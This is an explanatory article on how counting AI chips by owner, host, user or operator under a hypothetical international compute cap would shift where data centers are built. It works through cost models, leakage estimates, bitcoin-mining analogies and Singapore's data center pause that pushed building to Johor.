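# How counting AI chips by owner or by host would change where data centers are built

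## Assigning an AI chip to a country: owner, host and user

A national cap on AI chips is a limit that an international agreement would set on each country's AI computing capacity. AI chips are the processors that companies use to train and run AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) made by Nvidia, and the largest data centers hold hundreds of thousands of them. Because the most capable models need so many chips, some researchers think governments could count and inspect the chips, much as they count nuclear material.

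No agreement capping each country's AI chips is in force. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, sketched how inspectors might check national accounts of AI chips, but labelled the sketch hypothetical and not a policy suggestion. Under such an agreement, each member country would have a cap, while non-members would have none. A member below its cap would have headroom.

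A cap cannot work without an attribution rule, which determines the country each chip counts toward. Every plausible rule would count a chip that a US company owns and uses in Texas toward the US total. Nuclear treaties mostly deal with cases that simple. As Baker describes, states that have renounced nuclear weapons must declare the amount and location of all nuclear material in their territory, and the country where the material is located is responsible for it. Uranium is used where it is located, but a company in Texas can own a chip in Malaysia that trains a model for engineers in Beijing.

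### Owner, operator, host and user

The owner of a chip is the company that holds title to it. The operator is the company that runs the data center or rents out its computing power over the internet as a cloud service. The host is the country where the chip is located. The user is the customer whose programs run on it.

Owner and user are often different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading US developers, own little of the capacity they train on. Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and Google supply most of it, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing power. Ownership can also be hard to determine. Outside investors own part of some data centers through joint ventures, including some sites of the developer xAI. Epoch AI assigns chips to companies without strict legal criteria, but a treaty would need a firmer definition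 of ownership.

The term "operator" is even looser. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) counts a company as an operator if it runs a data center or provides cloud services from one, but not if it only supplies money or hardware. That definition includes both Google, which owns the machines it rents out, and Equinix, whose tenants commonly bring their own.

Each of these three roles gives a rule for assigning a chip to a country. Under owner counting, a chip counts for the country where its owner, or the owner's ultimate parent company, is based. Under host counting, it counts for the country where it is located. Under a user test, the assignment depends only on who uses the chip's computing power.

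Counting chips by host rests on the territorial principle of international law. Under the Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law, an influential American summary, a state may make law for "persons, property, and conduct within its territory" (reproduced in H2O's *Chua Han Mow v. United States*, a page in an online law casebook). Counting by owner rests on the nationality principle, which lets a state make law for its own nationals abroad, including companies. The Restatement's text on this principle, reproduced in H2O's *United States v. Walczak* (1986), covers the conduct of nationals as well as their interests. Counting by user could therefore also rest on nationality, with the customer's home state responsible for what the customer does on rented machines.

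A company's nationality is less obvious than a person's. Article 9 of the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Diplomatic Protection* (2006), which concern a state's right to take up its nationals' claims against another state, gives a corporation the nationality of the country under whose law it was incorporated. The exception is a company that foreigners control and that does no substantial business where it was incorporated. If its management and financial control are both in one other country, it takes that country's nationality. Suppose a US cloud company held its Malaysian data center through a Malaysian subsidiary. The subsidiary would do real business in Malaysia, so the exception would not apply and it would count as Malaysian. Owner counting based on this test would often give the same answer as host counting, which is why the definition above refers to the ultimate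 parent.

Richardson and colleagues point out that the host government, the operator's home government and the government of the people whose data is stored may all claim jurisdiction over a data center at once. They add that actual control depends on enforcement power, company cooperation and existing agreements. Overlapping claims are workable in law but not in an accounting system, which has to count each chip exactly once. If the United States counted by owner and Malaysia by host, a US company's chips in Malaysia would be counted twice. If the two countries swapped rules, neither would count them.

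### One data center under each rule

Suppose a US company owns the chips in a data center in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. The chips have the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. A Singaporean firm runs the building, and a Chinese AI developer rents all the capacity.

| Rule | Fact that decides | Country that carries the 100,000 | Change that would move them to another account |
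|---|---|---|---|
| Owner counting | Home of the owner's ultimate parent | United States | Selling the chips, or the company, to a foreign buyer |
| Host counting | Location of the chips | Malaysia | Installing the chips in another country |
| User test | Home of the customer | China | Finding a new tenant |
| Counting by operator | Home of the firm that runs the building | Singapore | Signing a new management contract |

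Which countries join the agreement matters as much as the counting rule. If the United States and China joined but Malaysia did not, the 100,000 chips would go uncounted under host counting. Owner counting would still assign them to the United States, and a user test would still assign them to China. If Malaysia joined but China did not, the chips would instead go uncounted under the user test.

The example is simple because it has a single tenant. Cloud companies commonly bill AI computing by the GPU-hour, as *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes, so one chip may serve customers from several countries in a day. A user test would have to measure hours of use or cover only long leases of large clusters. It would also have to specify who counts as the user when a Chinese developer runs a chatbot on the chips for customers in Brazil.

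There is a real case close to the example. *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* (Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports that many in the industry believe Oracle, a US company, rents most of its Southeast Asian GPU capacity to ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok. Oracle leases space there from the developer DayOne, whose largest customer is ByteDance. ByteDance also planned to use about 36,000 Nvidia chips in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian firm, according to The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*. The two arrangements have the same host and the same user, but counting by owner would assign only Oracle's chips to the United States.

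A chip's location can be easier to observe than its owner. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates from satellite images and company disclosures that one DayOne campus in Johor has the computing power of 584,000 H100s, but it lists the chips' owner as unknown. Those chips could be assigned to Malaysia as the host now, but assigning them to the owner's country would first require seeing the contracts. Location records can also be wrong. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a finding that trade data are consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia.

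### Units of computing power

Chips differ greatly in computing power, so a cap would need a common unit rather than a count of chips. Epoch AI uses the H100-equivalent, which divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by an H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers involved. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. Both units measure theoretical peak performance, but a chip's useful output depends on the task.

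Analysts who cannot see the chips often measure electricity in gigawatts instead. This choice of unit can change a country's total more than the rule for assigning chips to countries would. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, using Epoch AI's ownership data, puts China's share of the world's AI computing power at about 5 percent in H100-equivalents but 11.5 percent in gigawatts, because Chinese hardware draws more power for the same work.

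### What the rules would give today

US companies own most of the AI computing power that Epoch AI tracks. Five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. The full US share must be higher, since that figure excludes CoreWeave, xAI and every smaller US owner. Chinese companies held just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and capacity they rented abroad, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

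*AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest estimate by location, based on an inventory of data centers compiled from public records. It found 13.8 gigawatts of AI-oriented capacity worldwide in 2024, of which the United States hosted 9.2 gigawatts, or 67 percent. Under announced plans, the worldwide total would reach 48.5 gigawatts by 2030, with 73 percent in the United States. China would be next with 2.5 gigawatts. With no cap in place, construction is concentrating in the United States, although some small hosts are growing quickly. The same plans imply an eightfold rise in Malaysia's AI electricity demand. In an older estimate, from May 2025, Epoch AI measured the performance of large GPU clusters and attributed about three quarters of it to the United States and 15 percent to China.

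The US share is 71 percent by owner and 67 to 75 percent by host, but these estimates are not comparable enough to show whether the rule matters much for the United States. The ownership figure covers only five companies, and the estimates differ in date, unit and coverage. China's shares, 5 percent by owner and 15 percent by host, are no more comparable, since foreign companies are unlikely to own enough chips inside China to explain the gap. A list of where each company keeps its chips would settle the matter, but according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, the precise spread of the big US cloud companies' data centers across countries is not public.

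Richardson and colleagues come closest to filling that gap. They catalogued 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, spread across 123 countries and worth $360 billion. US companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 percent of the investment value, so they were worth more on average than the others. Among projects with a reported AI use, the US share of value was 56 percent. Chinese companies operated 8 percent of all projects, accounting for 5 percent of the value, most of it inside China.

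From this the paper derives a rough world total. It takes an estimate by Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, that 54 percent of capacity stands on US soil, and adds 48 percent of the remaining 46 percent:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

The United States would have 54 percent of the world's capacity if it were counted by location, and about 76 percent if it were counted by the operator's nationality. This difference of 22 percentage points is the best available indication of how much the US share would change between host counting and counting by company nationality.

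This estimate is rough. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent building. Investment value is used as a proxy for computing power, although land costs, labor costs and bulk discounts vary by country. Synergy's figure covers the large data centers of the biggest cloud companies, whether or not they are used for AI, but the formula applies it to the whole world. The researchers found no operator for 53 percent of projects, representing 36 percent of value, and the 48 percent figure counts all of these as non-American. US companies had about 75 percent of the value among projects with a known operator, and using that share in the formula would raise the American total to nearly nine tenths. Missing information on China has the opposite effect, making the American total too high, because Chinese data centers seldom have US operators. The operator is also not always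 the owner, so even a perfect version of this count would only approximate counting by owner.

No comparable national totals exist for chips counted by user. The gap matters most for China, because its companies rent capacity abroad that its 5 percent share by owner leaves out. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, and 5 percent of that is about 855,000. The Nusajaya campus alone, at 584,000, is more than half as large. If Chinese companies rented most of that campus, counting by user would give China a far larger total than counting by owner.

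### Where a rule could push chips

An attribution rule could push chips to countries outside the agreement, to allied countries, or to a company's home country. If the United States had used up its cap, a US company that wanted more chips would gain from any arrangement that kept them from counting toward that cap. The gain would grow with the shadow price, which is the yearly value of one more permitted chip to the companies that the cap holds back.

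Counting AI chips by host country would give US companies a reason to put data centers abroad, where the chips would not count toward the US total. A data center in a country outside the agreement would not count toward any member's total, which would encourage companies to build there. A data center could also go to an ally that had joined the agreement and had room under its limit. It would then count toward the ally's total, while the US company still owned it and used it from California.

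Counting chips by owner would remove both gains, because a US company's chips would count toward the American cap whether they were in Johor or Texas. The company would save no allowance by building abroad, so it might as well build at home if it could get the electricity there. It could also sell the chips to a foreign company and rent them back, which would change the owner on paper without moving the hardware.

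## How a counting rule changes the cost of a site

A company choosing a site for its chips already weighs electricity, land, taxes and financing. A binding cap adds another cost, the shadow price of the slot each chip uses. A small model shows when moving or selling a chip avoids that cost. The model is an illustration with invented dollar amounts, not a finding from any study of AI caps.

### Ordinary cost plus shadow price

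Let c_j be the ordinary yearly cost of one H100-equivalent at site j. It covers the hardware, spread over its working life, along with the building, electricity, staff, taxes and interest. Let λ be the shadow price of the account that the chip counts on. It is zero for a non-member and for a member with headroom, because nobody there is waiting for a slot. The full yearly cost is then:

full cost at site j = c_j + λ

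Under host counting, λ depends on the site. A company gains by moving a chip from home (h) to site j when

λ_h − λ_j > (c_j − c_h) + m

where m is the cost of the move, expressed per year. The left side is the saving in shadow price, and the right side is what the company pays to get it.

Under owner counting, λ depends on the owner and stays the same at every site. It cancels out of the comparison:

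0 > (c_j − c_h) + m

The company moves only if the foreign site is cheaper by more than the cost of moving, and in that case it would have moved without a cap. A change of owner, however, does change λ. If t is the yearly cost of transferring ownership, a transfer pays when

λ_old owner − λ_new owner > t

Suppose a chip costs $10,000 a year at home and $11,500 at a site in a non-member country, and moving it costs $1,000 a year. The shadow price is $4,000 at home and zero abroad.

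| Choice | Yearly cost under host counting | Yearly cost under owner counting |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the chip at home with the same owner | $14,000 | $14,000 |
| Move it abroad with the same owner | $12,500 | $16,500 |
| Keep it at home and transfer it to a non-member's company | $14,000 + t | $10,000 + t |

The move is worth $1,500 a year under host counting but loses $2,500 a year under owner counting. Owner counting also makes it worthwhile to transfer ownership if the transfer costs less than $4,000 a year, whereas the same transfer would bring no benefit under host counting to offset its cost.

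Tax economists have studied a similar trade-off. Owner counting resembles a tax that a company's home country charges on its worldwide income, and host counting resembles a tax that each country charges on activity within its borders. *Economic Theory of the Optimal Taxation of Multinational Profit* (Devereux, 2016) summarizes a simple theory in which a worldwide tax with full credit for foreign taxes does not distort the choice of location. Exempting foreign income does not distort the choice of owner, a property that *Evaluating International Tax Reform* (Desai and Hines, 2003) named capital ownership neutrality. Governments cannot generally achieve both. Companies adjust both location and ownership in response to taxes. Griffith, Hines and Sørensen note that investing abroad avoids local capital taxes, and Hines (2003) reports considerable evidence that ownership patterns follow home-country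 tax rules.

Devereux describes a tax that, in theory, would change neither choice. It would fall only on economic rent, the profit beyond what an investment needs to go ahead, and would give full relief for the cost of buying an asset. A cap gives no such relief, and its shadow price applies to every additional chip, including one that would barely break even.

### How large the numbers might be

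The invented $10,000 per chip is close to the yearly cost at a large American data center today. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt US site filled with recent Nvidia servers would cost $8.5 million per megawatt each year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts held about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or one for every 1.1 kilowatts. At that ratio, each H100-equivalent costs roughly $9,500 a year. The figure would probably be lower for a site with only the newest chips, since OpenAI's fleet included older ones. The working life of the hardware matters more. The one-gigawatt site costs $8.5 billion a year in the main estimate, but about $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

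The shadow price of a cap that doesn't exist can't be observed, but current rents give a rough idea of what extra capacity is worth. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its capacity grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Dividing the spending by the midpoint of that range gives about $15,000 a year per H100-equivalent, about $5,500 more than the cost estimate. Part of the difference is the cloud companies' overhead and profit, and the midpoint is a crude average for a fleet growing that fast. Still, a shadow price of a few thousand dollars a year per H100-equivalent is plausible.

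Today's high prices come from a shortage of chips and power. A cap looser than the supply of chips would have no shadow price. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, has countries agree to limit growth in computing production to a factor of four each year. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown by only about 2.5 times a year since 2024, so such a limit would not currently restrict anyone. The scenario assumes much stronger demand later. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes the scenario's account of 2032, when the United States has a cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents and 80 million robots. By then permits are the main constraint, at around $200,000 for each robot. The reviewer thinks that price is too low given the scenario's assumptions. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario, describes it as a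 proposal and not a prediction in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

The shadow price would also fall as companies relocated, because each company that goes abroad stops competing for permits at home. Suppose a non-member could host any number of new chips at $1,500 a year above the home cost. Companies would keep going there until a home permit was worth only $1,500, because nobody would pay more for a permit than the extra cost of doing without one. The $4,000 price in the example could last only while foreign sites were scarce. Under owner counting, the cost of transferring ownership would limit the price in the same way. If permit prices stayed flat while demand for computing rose sharply, regulators would have reason to suspect that the growth was going elsewhere.

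### Measuring leakage

In climate policy, "carbon leakage" means polluters moving to places with laxer rules. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) coin "AI leakage" for companies relocating to avoid buying computing allowances. They infer the problem from climate policy and do not measure it in AI.

Leakage is the capacity that a cap adds outside the agreement, divided by the capacity it removes inside. Suppose that without a cap, members would have 10 million H100-equivalents next year and non-members 1 million. With the cap, members have 7 million and non-members 2.2 million. The cap has removed 3 million inside and added 1.2 million outside, so leakage is 40 percent and the world total falls by 1.8 million. Leakage from relocation would usually stay below 100 percent, because computing abroad costs more and some buyers would drop out.

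Leakage has to be measured against a world without the cap, not against the year before, because in an industry growing this fast non-members would have added chips anyway. If they had 400,000 H100-equivalents the previous year, a before-and-after comparison would count all 1.8 million of their growth as an effect of the cap and put leakage at 60 percent.

A chip that goes to an ally with its own cap does not count as leakage, because it counts toward that cap. It can still raise the world total if the ally would otherwise have left that room under its cap unused. Under owner counting, a sale can remove a chip from a member's account without the chip moving, so "outside the agreement" has to mean not counted in any member's account, wherever the chip is.

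### How governments pass the cap on to companies

A national cap binds a government, but companies choose most sites. If the United States signed an agreement and did nothing more, Microsoft would face no shadow price and could keep building in Texas. The incentives in the model appear only when the government passes the limit on to companies, for instance by auctioning permits, giving them away or issuing licenses. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) includes state-issued computing permits in its survey of ways to spread the income from AI. It also warns that taxes on capital would need international cooperation, because capital moves across borders much more easily than workers do.

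Free permits might seem to remove the reason to leave, and Bornstein and Bedi propose free allocation as their remedy for leakage. Their own mathematics shows why this may not be enough. Their scheme limits the power that companies use to run AI models for customers, leaving out training, but the reasoning carries over to a cap on chips. A company uses x units of computing at a running cost of a per unit, and can buy or sell allowances at a price of b. More computing improves its models, with returns that shrink at a rate set by k. The company's best choice is:

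x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

The formula does not include the number of free allowances, because using an allowance means giving up the chance to sell it. With k equal to 1 and both a and b equal to 0.01, the company uses about 7.1 units whether the government gave it 5 allowances or 50. With no cap, it would use 10. In the model, the shadow price of the limit is exactly b, the market price of an allowance.

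A company that could keep its free permits after leaving would therefore gain just as much as in the example by moving and selling them. Free permits discourage relocation only if a company loses them when it leaves. Bornstein and Bedi's preferred formula meets this condition because it multiplies a company's output by an efficiency benchmark and an adjustment factor, so a company that moved its output abroad would lose the permits tied to it. But the total number of free permits would then rise with the industry's output, which is incompatible with a fixed national cap. The government would have to tighten the benchmark whenever the industry grew, which would reduce the reward for staying.

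If companies could not trade licenses, some would face more pressure to build abroad than others. A company with spare licenses would not value another, while a company that the government had refused a license might pay far more than $4,000 for one. Established firms would tend to stay and newcomers would tend to look abroad, even though both faced the same national cap.

### New orders and installed chips

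Sending a new order to a different address is much cheaper than moving a working cluster. In the example, a new chip has no moving cost, so placing it abroad under host counting saves $2,500 a year, compared with $1,500 for moving an installed chip. If the shadow price at home were $2,000, companies would send new orders abroad but leave installed chips in place.

A company gains less from moving an older chip because it has fewer years to recover the cost of the move. Epoch AI's cost model converts a server's price into a yearly cost by multiplying it by 0.24, which covers both wear and interest. At that rate, a moving cost of $1,000 a year equals a one-time cost of about $4,200 for packing, shipping, reinstallation and lost working time. If the chip has only two useful years left, the company must recover more than $2,000 a year, and its gain from moving shrinks to about $400 a year. If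 the chip has one year left, the company loses about $1,700 by moving it.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI chips, measured in H100-equivalents, tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of that year. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total by then, but probably only 12 to 16 million were running, depending on whether installation takes one quarter or two. The owners of the other 4 to 8 million could have sent them to a different site without dismantling anything, provided that another building with power was ready.

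If quarterly additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI finds they have since 2024, chips sold in the previous twelve months will continue to make up about 60 percent of the stock. Under a cap frozen at today's level, after a year of normal growth companies would want new chips equal to 1.5 times everything already installed. Host counting could redirect all of that growth without any existing chips being moved.

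A cap set below the installed stock would be harder to escape, because companies would have to switch off, sell or move working chips. The value of m would then matter a great deal. Relocation therefore costs less per chip under an agreement that only slows growth than under one that requires cuts.

### Ordinary costs that limit a move

Most of the cost of owning a data center is the same wherever it is built. Servers account for 60 percent of the total for a one-gigawatt data center, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and companies buy them on a world market. Local prices mainly affect the other 40 percent.

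Electricity is a small part of a site's cost. Epoch AI's model assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, servers running at 71 percent of capacity, and 14 percent extra for cooling and other overhead. Under those assumptions, a one-gigawatt site would spend about $590 million a year on electricity, or 7 percent of its total cost. Doubling the electricity price would add about $660 a year per H100-equivalent, far less than a shadow price of $4,000. Bornstein and Bedi criticize a proposed data center tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, which would add about $410 a year per H100-equivalent, partly because companies would relocate to avoid it.

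A one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If lenders charged three percentage points more interest in a country they considered risky, the yearly cost would rise by roughly $0.7 billion, more than the entire electricity bill. Non-members with weak courts or unstable governments would therefore be expensive hosts even if they offered cheap power.

Power limits where data centers can be built mainly through how long companies must wait for it. *Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a company can open a very large data center in one to two years, even where the grid is crowded, but a new transmission line takes four to eight. It cites waits for a grid connection of five to seven years in Northern Virginia and more than a decade in the United Kingdom. The shortage is local. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data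 centers and artificial intelligence use* puts data centers at 5 percent of US electricity use, with much of the world's data center demand falling on a few grids.

Qu and colleagues also modeled where companies would build new data centers in 2030, across more than 4,000 regions, if they could send the work over fiber-optic cables to wherever power, water, land and financing were most favorable. In the model, 45 to 47 percent of the relocated capacity would come from the United States. Canada would receive 47 percent of the relocated capacity if demand for AI grew slowly, and 29 percent if demand grew fast and good sites became scarce. The Nordic countries and the Arabian Peninsula would also gain capacity.

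In the slow-growth case, building near existing hubs with private power plants cost $17.70 per watt, and relocation cut that to $9.60. At 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, and with Epoch AI's factor of 0.13 for turning building costs into yearly ones, the saving is about $1,200 a year per H100-equivalent. For a company facing a long queue at home, the cost of building abroad (c_j) could thus be lower than the cost at home (c_h). The company would then have a reason to build abroad under either counting rule, so owner counting would not bring the data center back.

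Companies have not followed that map so far. Customs records suggest that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI. This does not contradict the model, which deals with future capacity and sets no limit on how much data the cables can carry. But it does suggest that American sites have advantages that a model of power, land and water leaves out, and a shadow price would have to outweigh those too.

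Distance limits where some AI work can run. Qu and colleagues allow 100 milliseconds for a request to reach a data center and return an answer, including 5 milliseconds of processing. That allows a distance of about 7,900 kilometers, given the speed they assume for signals in cables and an allowance for indirect routes. A data center in London could therefore serve users in Virginia, but one in Abu Dhabi could not. They assume that a quarter of AI work can run anywhere, 5 percent must stay where it is, and the rest must meet the time limit. Cutting the limit to 50 milliseconds raised the share of delayed capacity that still could not connect by only about 3 percent. Distance therefore narrows the choice of host but doesn't prevent relocation. The electricity for sending data costs only about half a cent per gigabyte.

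Training is the easiest work to move, because nobody is waiting for an immediate answer. IFP's *Special Compute Zones*, a proposal for faster construction in the United States, points out that developers can place training clusters wherever power is available. But training clusters also hold valuable secrets. rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones* argues that huge investments in AI infrastructure will be worth little if adversaries can sabotage or steal what they produce. The cost of guards, hardened buildings and insurance can be included in c_j, but the model has no good way to price the theft of a leading AI system. Some developers might refuse to train in a non-member country at any realistic shadow price, yet still serve ordinary customers from there.

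### Building before the cap takes effect

A company that expected host counting could prepare foreign sites during treaty negotiations, before any cap took effect. The largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the negotiations could easily last longer than that.

The company could build the data center and connect its power before ordering the chips. At the $9.60 per watt in Qu and colleagues' model, an empty data center would cost about $1,400 a year for each H100-equivalent it could hold. Once the cap took effect, each new chip placed there would save $2,500 a year in the example. If the building stood empty for one year and then held chips for two years under the cap, the company would gain $3,600 per chip after paying for the empty year. If no cap arrived and the building stayed empty for all three years,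 it would lose $4,200 per chip. On average, the company would gain only if the chance of a cap with host counting was above about 54 percent. That threshold would be lower if it could lease out the building when no cap arrived. Under owner counting, the company could prepare by arranging a foreign buyer in advance.

How negotiators set each country's cap could create the opposite incentive. Some emissions schemes use grandfathering, in which a company's allowances depend on its past emissions. If chip caps were set the same way, at 90 percent of past capacity, a country would get nine slots for every ten chips counted toward it on the baseline date. At $4,000 a year per slot, each extra chip on that date would be worth $3,600 a year to the country. Under host counting, a government would therefore want as many chips as possible within its borders on that date, while its companies prepared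 to put later ones abroad. Negotiators could prevent a rush to install chips by choosing a baseline date that had already passed, but companies would still have a reason to prepare foreign sites.

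## Counting by host: moving to countries outside the agreement

Under host counting, a company could install its extra chips in a country with no cap and so have as many as it wants without breaking the rules. In the worked example, each new chip placed there saves the company $2,500 a year. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on regulating AI through cloud companies, points out that the big providers already have data centers in many places and that customers can use them remotely. The global market for computing power could therefore shift easily between countries.

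The host government could take part of the saving through taxes, land prices or electricity tariffs. At $2,500 per chip, a campus as large as DayOne's in Nusajaya, with the computing power of 584,000 H100s, would save about $1.5 billion a year. If only one non-member had suitable sites, its government could take most of that money and still attract companies. If several non-members competed, they would have to charge less.

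### What a host would have to offer

A non-member would need plenty of electricity, a supply of chips, reliable network links, and enough security and legal protection for owners to trust it. Bitcoin miners have often moved between countries, and their moves help show how much these things matter. Miners run specialized computers that compete to solve puzzles, and the winner earns bitcoin. Hashrate is the speed at which these computers guess solutions, so a country's share of the world's hashrate shows roughly how much mining it hosts.

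After China banned bitcoin mining in 2021, Kazakhstan, which had abundant energy, became the second-largest host, with 18.1 percent of the world's hashrate that August. Repeated power cuts late that year and a week-long internet shutdown in early 2022 then forced miners to suspend work, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). The government also raised taxes on mining and began pursuing unregistered miners. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) describes the electricity rationing and compulsory coin sales that followed. By mid-2026 Kazakhstan hosted only about 1.6 percent of the world's mining.

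An AI company would have more to lose from a host like that. Once the company has paid $38 billion for a one-gigawatt site, the government can raise taxes or ration power. The company could remove the servers but would have to abandon the building and grid connection.

War and weak courts also deter owners. Iran's hashrate fell from about 9 exahashes (billion billion guesses) per second to about 2 after US and Israeli strikes on its military and energy sites in February 2026. Venezuela has very large amounts of unused energy, but Philpot reports that it lacks the rule of law needed to attract large-scale foreign capital. Russia's share of global hashrate fell from 11.2 percent in August 2021 to 4.7 percent the following January, a drop the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance tentatively linked to political risk. But by mid-2026 Russia was the second-largest host, with 17.2 percent.

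Malaysia already meets most of these conditions. Seven banks lent DayOne a further 15 billion ringgit ($3.67 billion) for its Johor sites (Hsiao, 2026, *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion*). Banks would be unlikely to lend that much if they doubted they could enforce the loans.

Chip supply may be the hardest condition to meet, since few countries can make advanced chips. Bitcoin miners did not have this problem. George, Han and Salvo (2026), in *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries*, note that one Beijing company, Bitmain, made 70 percent of the world's mining machines in 2018, and that China kept exporting the machines after it banned their use at home. An AI agreement would probably include the countries that make the chips, which could refuse to supply non-members. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay arguing for limits on advanced AI, proposes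 such a refusal.

### Why a country would stay outside

A country with good data center sites and little AI industry of its own would lose the most by joining. If Malaysia joined under host counting, with a cap equal to the capacity it already hosts, foreign companies' chips would fill the cap. A Malaysian company that wanted its own cluster would then have to outbid them for slots. If Malaysia stayed outside the agreement, it could host both the foreign chips and the Malaysian cluster.

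But a country that stayed out might lose access to chips or to other benefits that members share, and it would still face the dangers the agreement was meant to reduce. Still, one small country would barely change those dangers by joining, whereas the income from hosting would go to that country alone. *Governing Through the Cloud* concludes that broad participation in international oversight of computing would take substantial diplomacy and economic incentives.

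Each country that stays out also makes membership less worthwhile for the rest. If L is the leakage rate, members have to give up 1/(1 − L) chips to lower the world total by one. At the 40 percent leakage of the earlier example, they give up 1.67 chips for each one removed. If another country with spare power left the agreement and leakage rose to 60 percent, they would have to give up 2.5, and at 80 percent they would have to give up 5. Each equal rise in leakage adds more to this number than the one before, so a government that was willing to accept a cap at the start might reasonably refuse after two or three others had left.

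This unraveling would slow as more countries left the agreement, because hosts competing for data centers would have to charge less and the shadow price itself would fall as capacity abroad grew. The first holdout would therefore earn the most per chip, and a country that left late would find the most profitable business already taken. Slower departures would not, however, restore the cap's effect on the world total.

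The closest evidence on membership comes from carbon markets, where governments cap emissions and companies trade permits. In *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026) combined the results of 25 modeling studies and found that predicted leakage fell by about 4.7 percentage points for every additional 10 percent of world emissions that the participating countries covered. Which countries joined also mattered a great deal. In one model they cite, leakage through lost competitiveness fell from 28 percent to 3 percent if China joined the EU's effort. For AI chips, the equivalent of China would be a country with gigawatts of spare power and good access to hardware. If a small country with neither stayed out, it would matter little.

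*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that governments gather chips into fewer countries and data centers as early as possible, so that fewer parties need to take part, though it notes that this may not be politically feasible. This would make existing chips easier to count, but it would not stop companies from sending new orders to other countries.

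### Singapore's pause and the growth of Johor

Singapore has already tried something close to host counting with a cap set at the existing level. From 2019 to 2022 it approved no new data centers, whoever owned them, because it was worried about electricity use and emissions. Johor, across a one-kilometer causeway, had no such limit. Singapore passed no law to impose the pause. Developers learned of it when they could not get permits, and officials acknowledged it only in late 2020, according to a trade feature republished by BeBeez.

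Singapore added roughly 150 megawatts of data center capacity a year between 2015 and 2020, according to a report cited in iTnews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand*. *Building Green Data Centres* (2022), by the law firm Rajah & Tann, gives a total of about 1,000 megawatts in 2021. Developers could still finish projects that already had approval, so construction continued for a while. The property firm JLL lists three data centers that opened in 2021 and another, owned by Google, that opened in August 2022.

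Johor responded slowly at first. Keppel, a Singaporean company, completed the state's first data center in 2020, and the Chinese developer GDS broke ground on a campus in Nusajaya in April 2022, according to W.Media's *Johor*. By February 2024, the market research firm DC Byte (2024) counted more than 1,500 megawatts in the state, most of it added in the previous three years. Amazon, Microsoft, Tencent and Alibaba have also made large investments in Malaysia, according to Pinsent Masons' *Singapore and Malaysia approach data centre development with different strategies*.

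Accounts of the boom often exaggerate Johor's growth by saying that its data center capacity went from 10 megawatts to 1,500 in three years. Mallesons' *Can the data centre goldrush go green?* makes clear that the 10 megawatts were already running, while DC Byte's total of 1,500 includes sites under construction and projects in early planning.

The pause also cannot account for all of Johor's 1,500 megawatts. If Singapore had kept adding 150 megawatts a year, it would have added about 450 megawatts during the three years without approvals, less than a third of Johor's total. Singapore might have grown faster than that as demand rose, and it stayed strict after it lifted the pause. Linklaters' *Singapore announces at least 300 megawatts increase in data centre capacity* reports that in May 2024 Singapore planned to add at least 300 megawatts in the near term. Even so, the worldwide rush to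 build for AI probably explains much of Johor's later growth. The pause mainly affected where the first campuses went. Land, cheaper power and cable links to Singapore made Johor the obvious alternative, as Rajah & Tann's *Rise of Johor as Data Centre Hub* (2024) explains, and once developers had built there, others followed.

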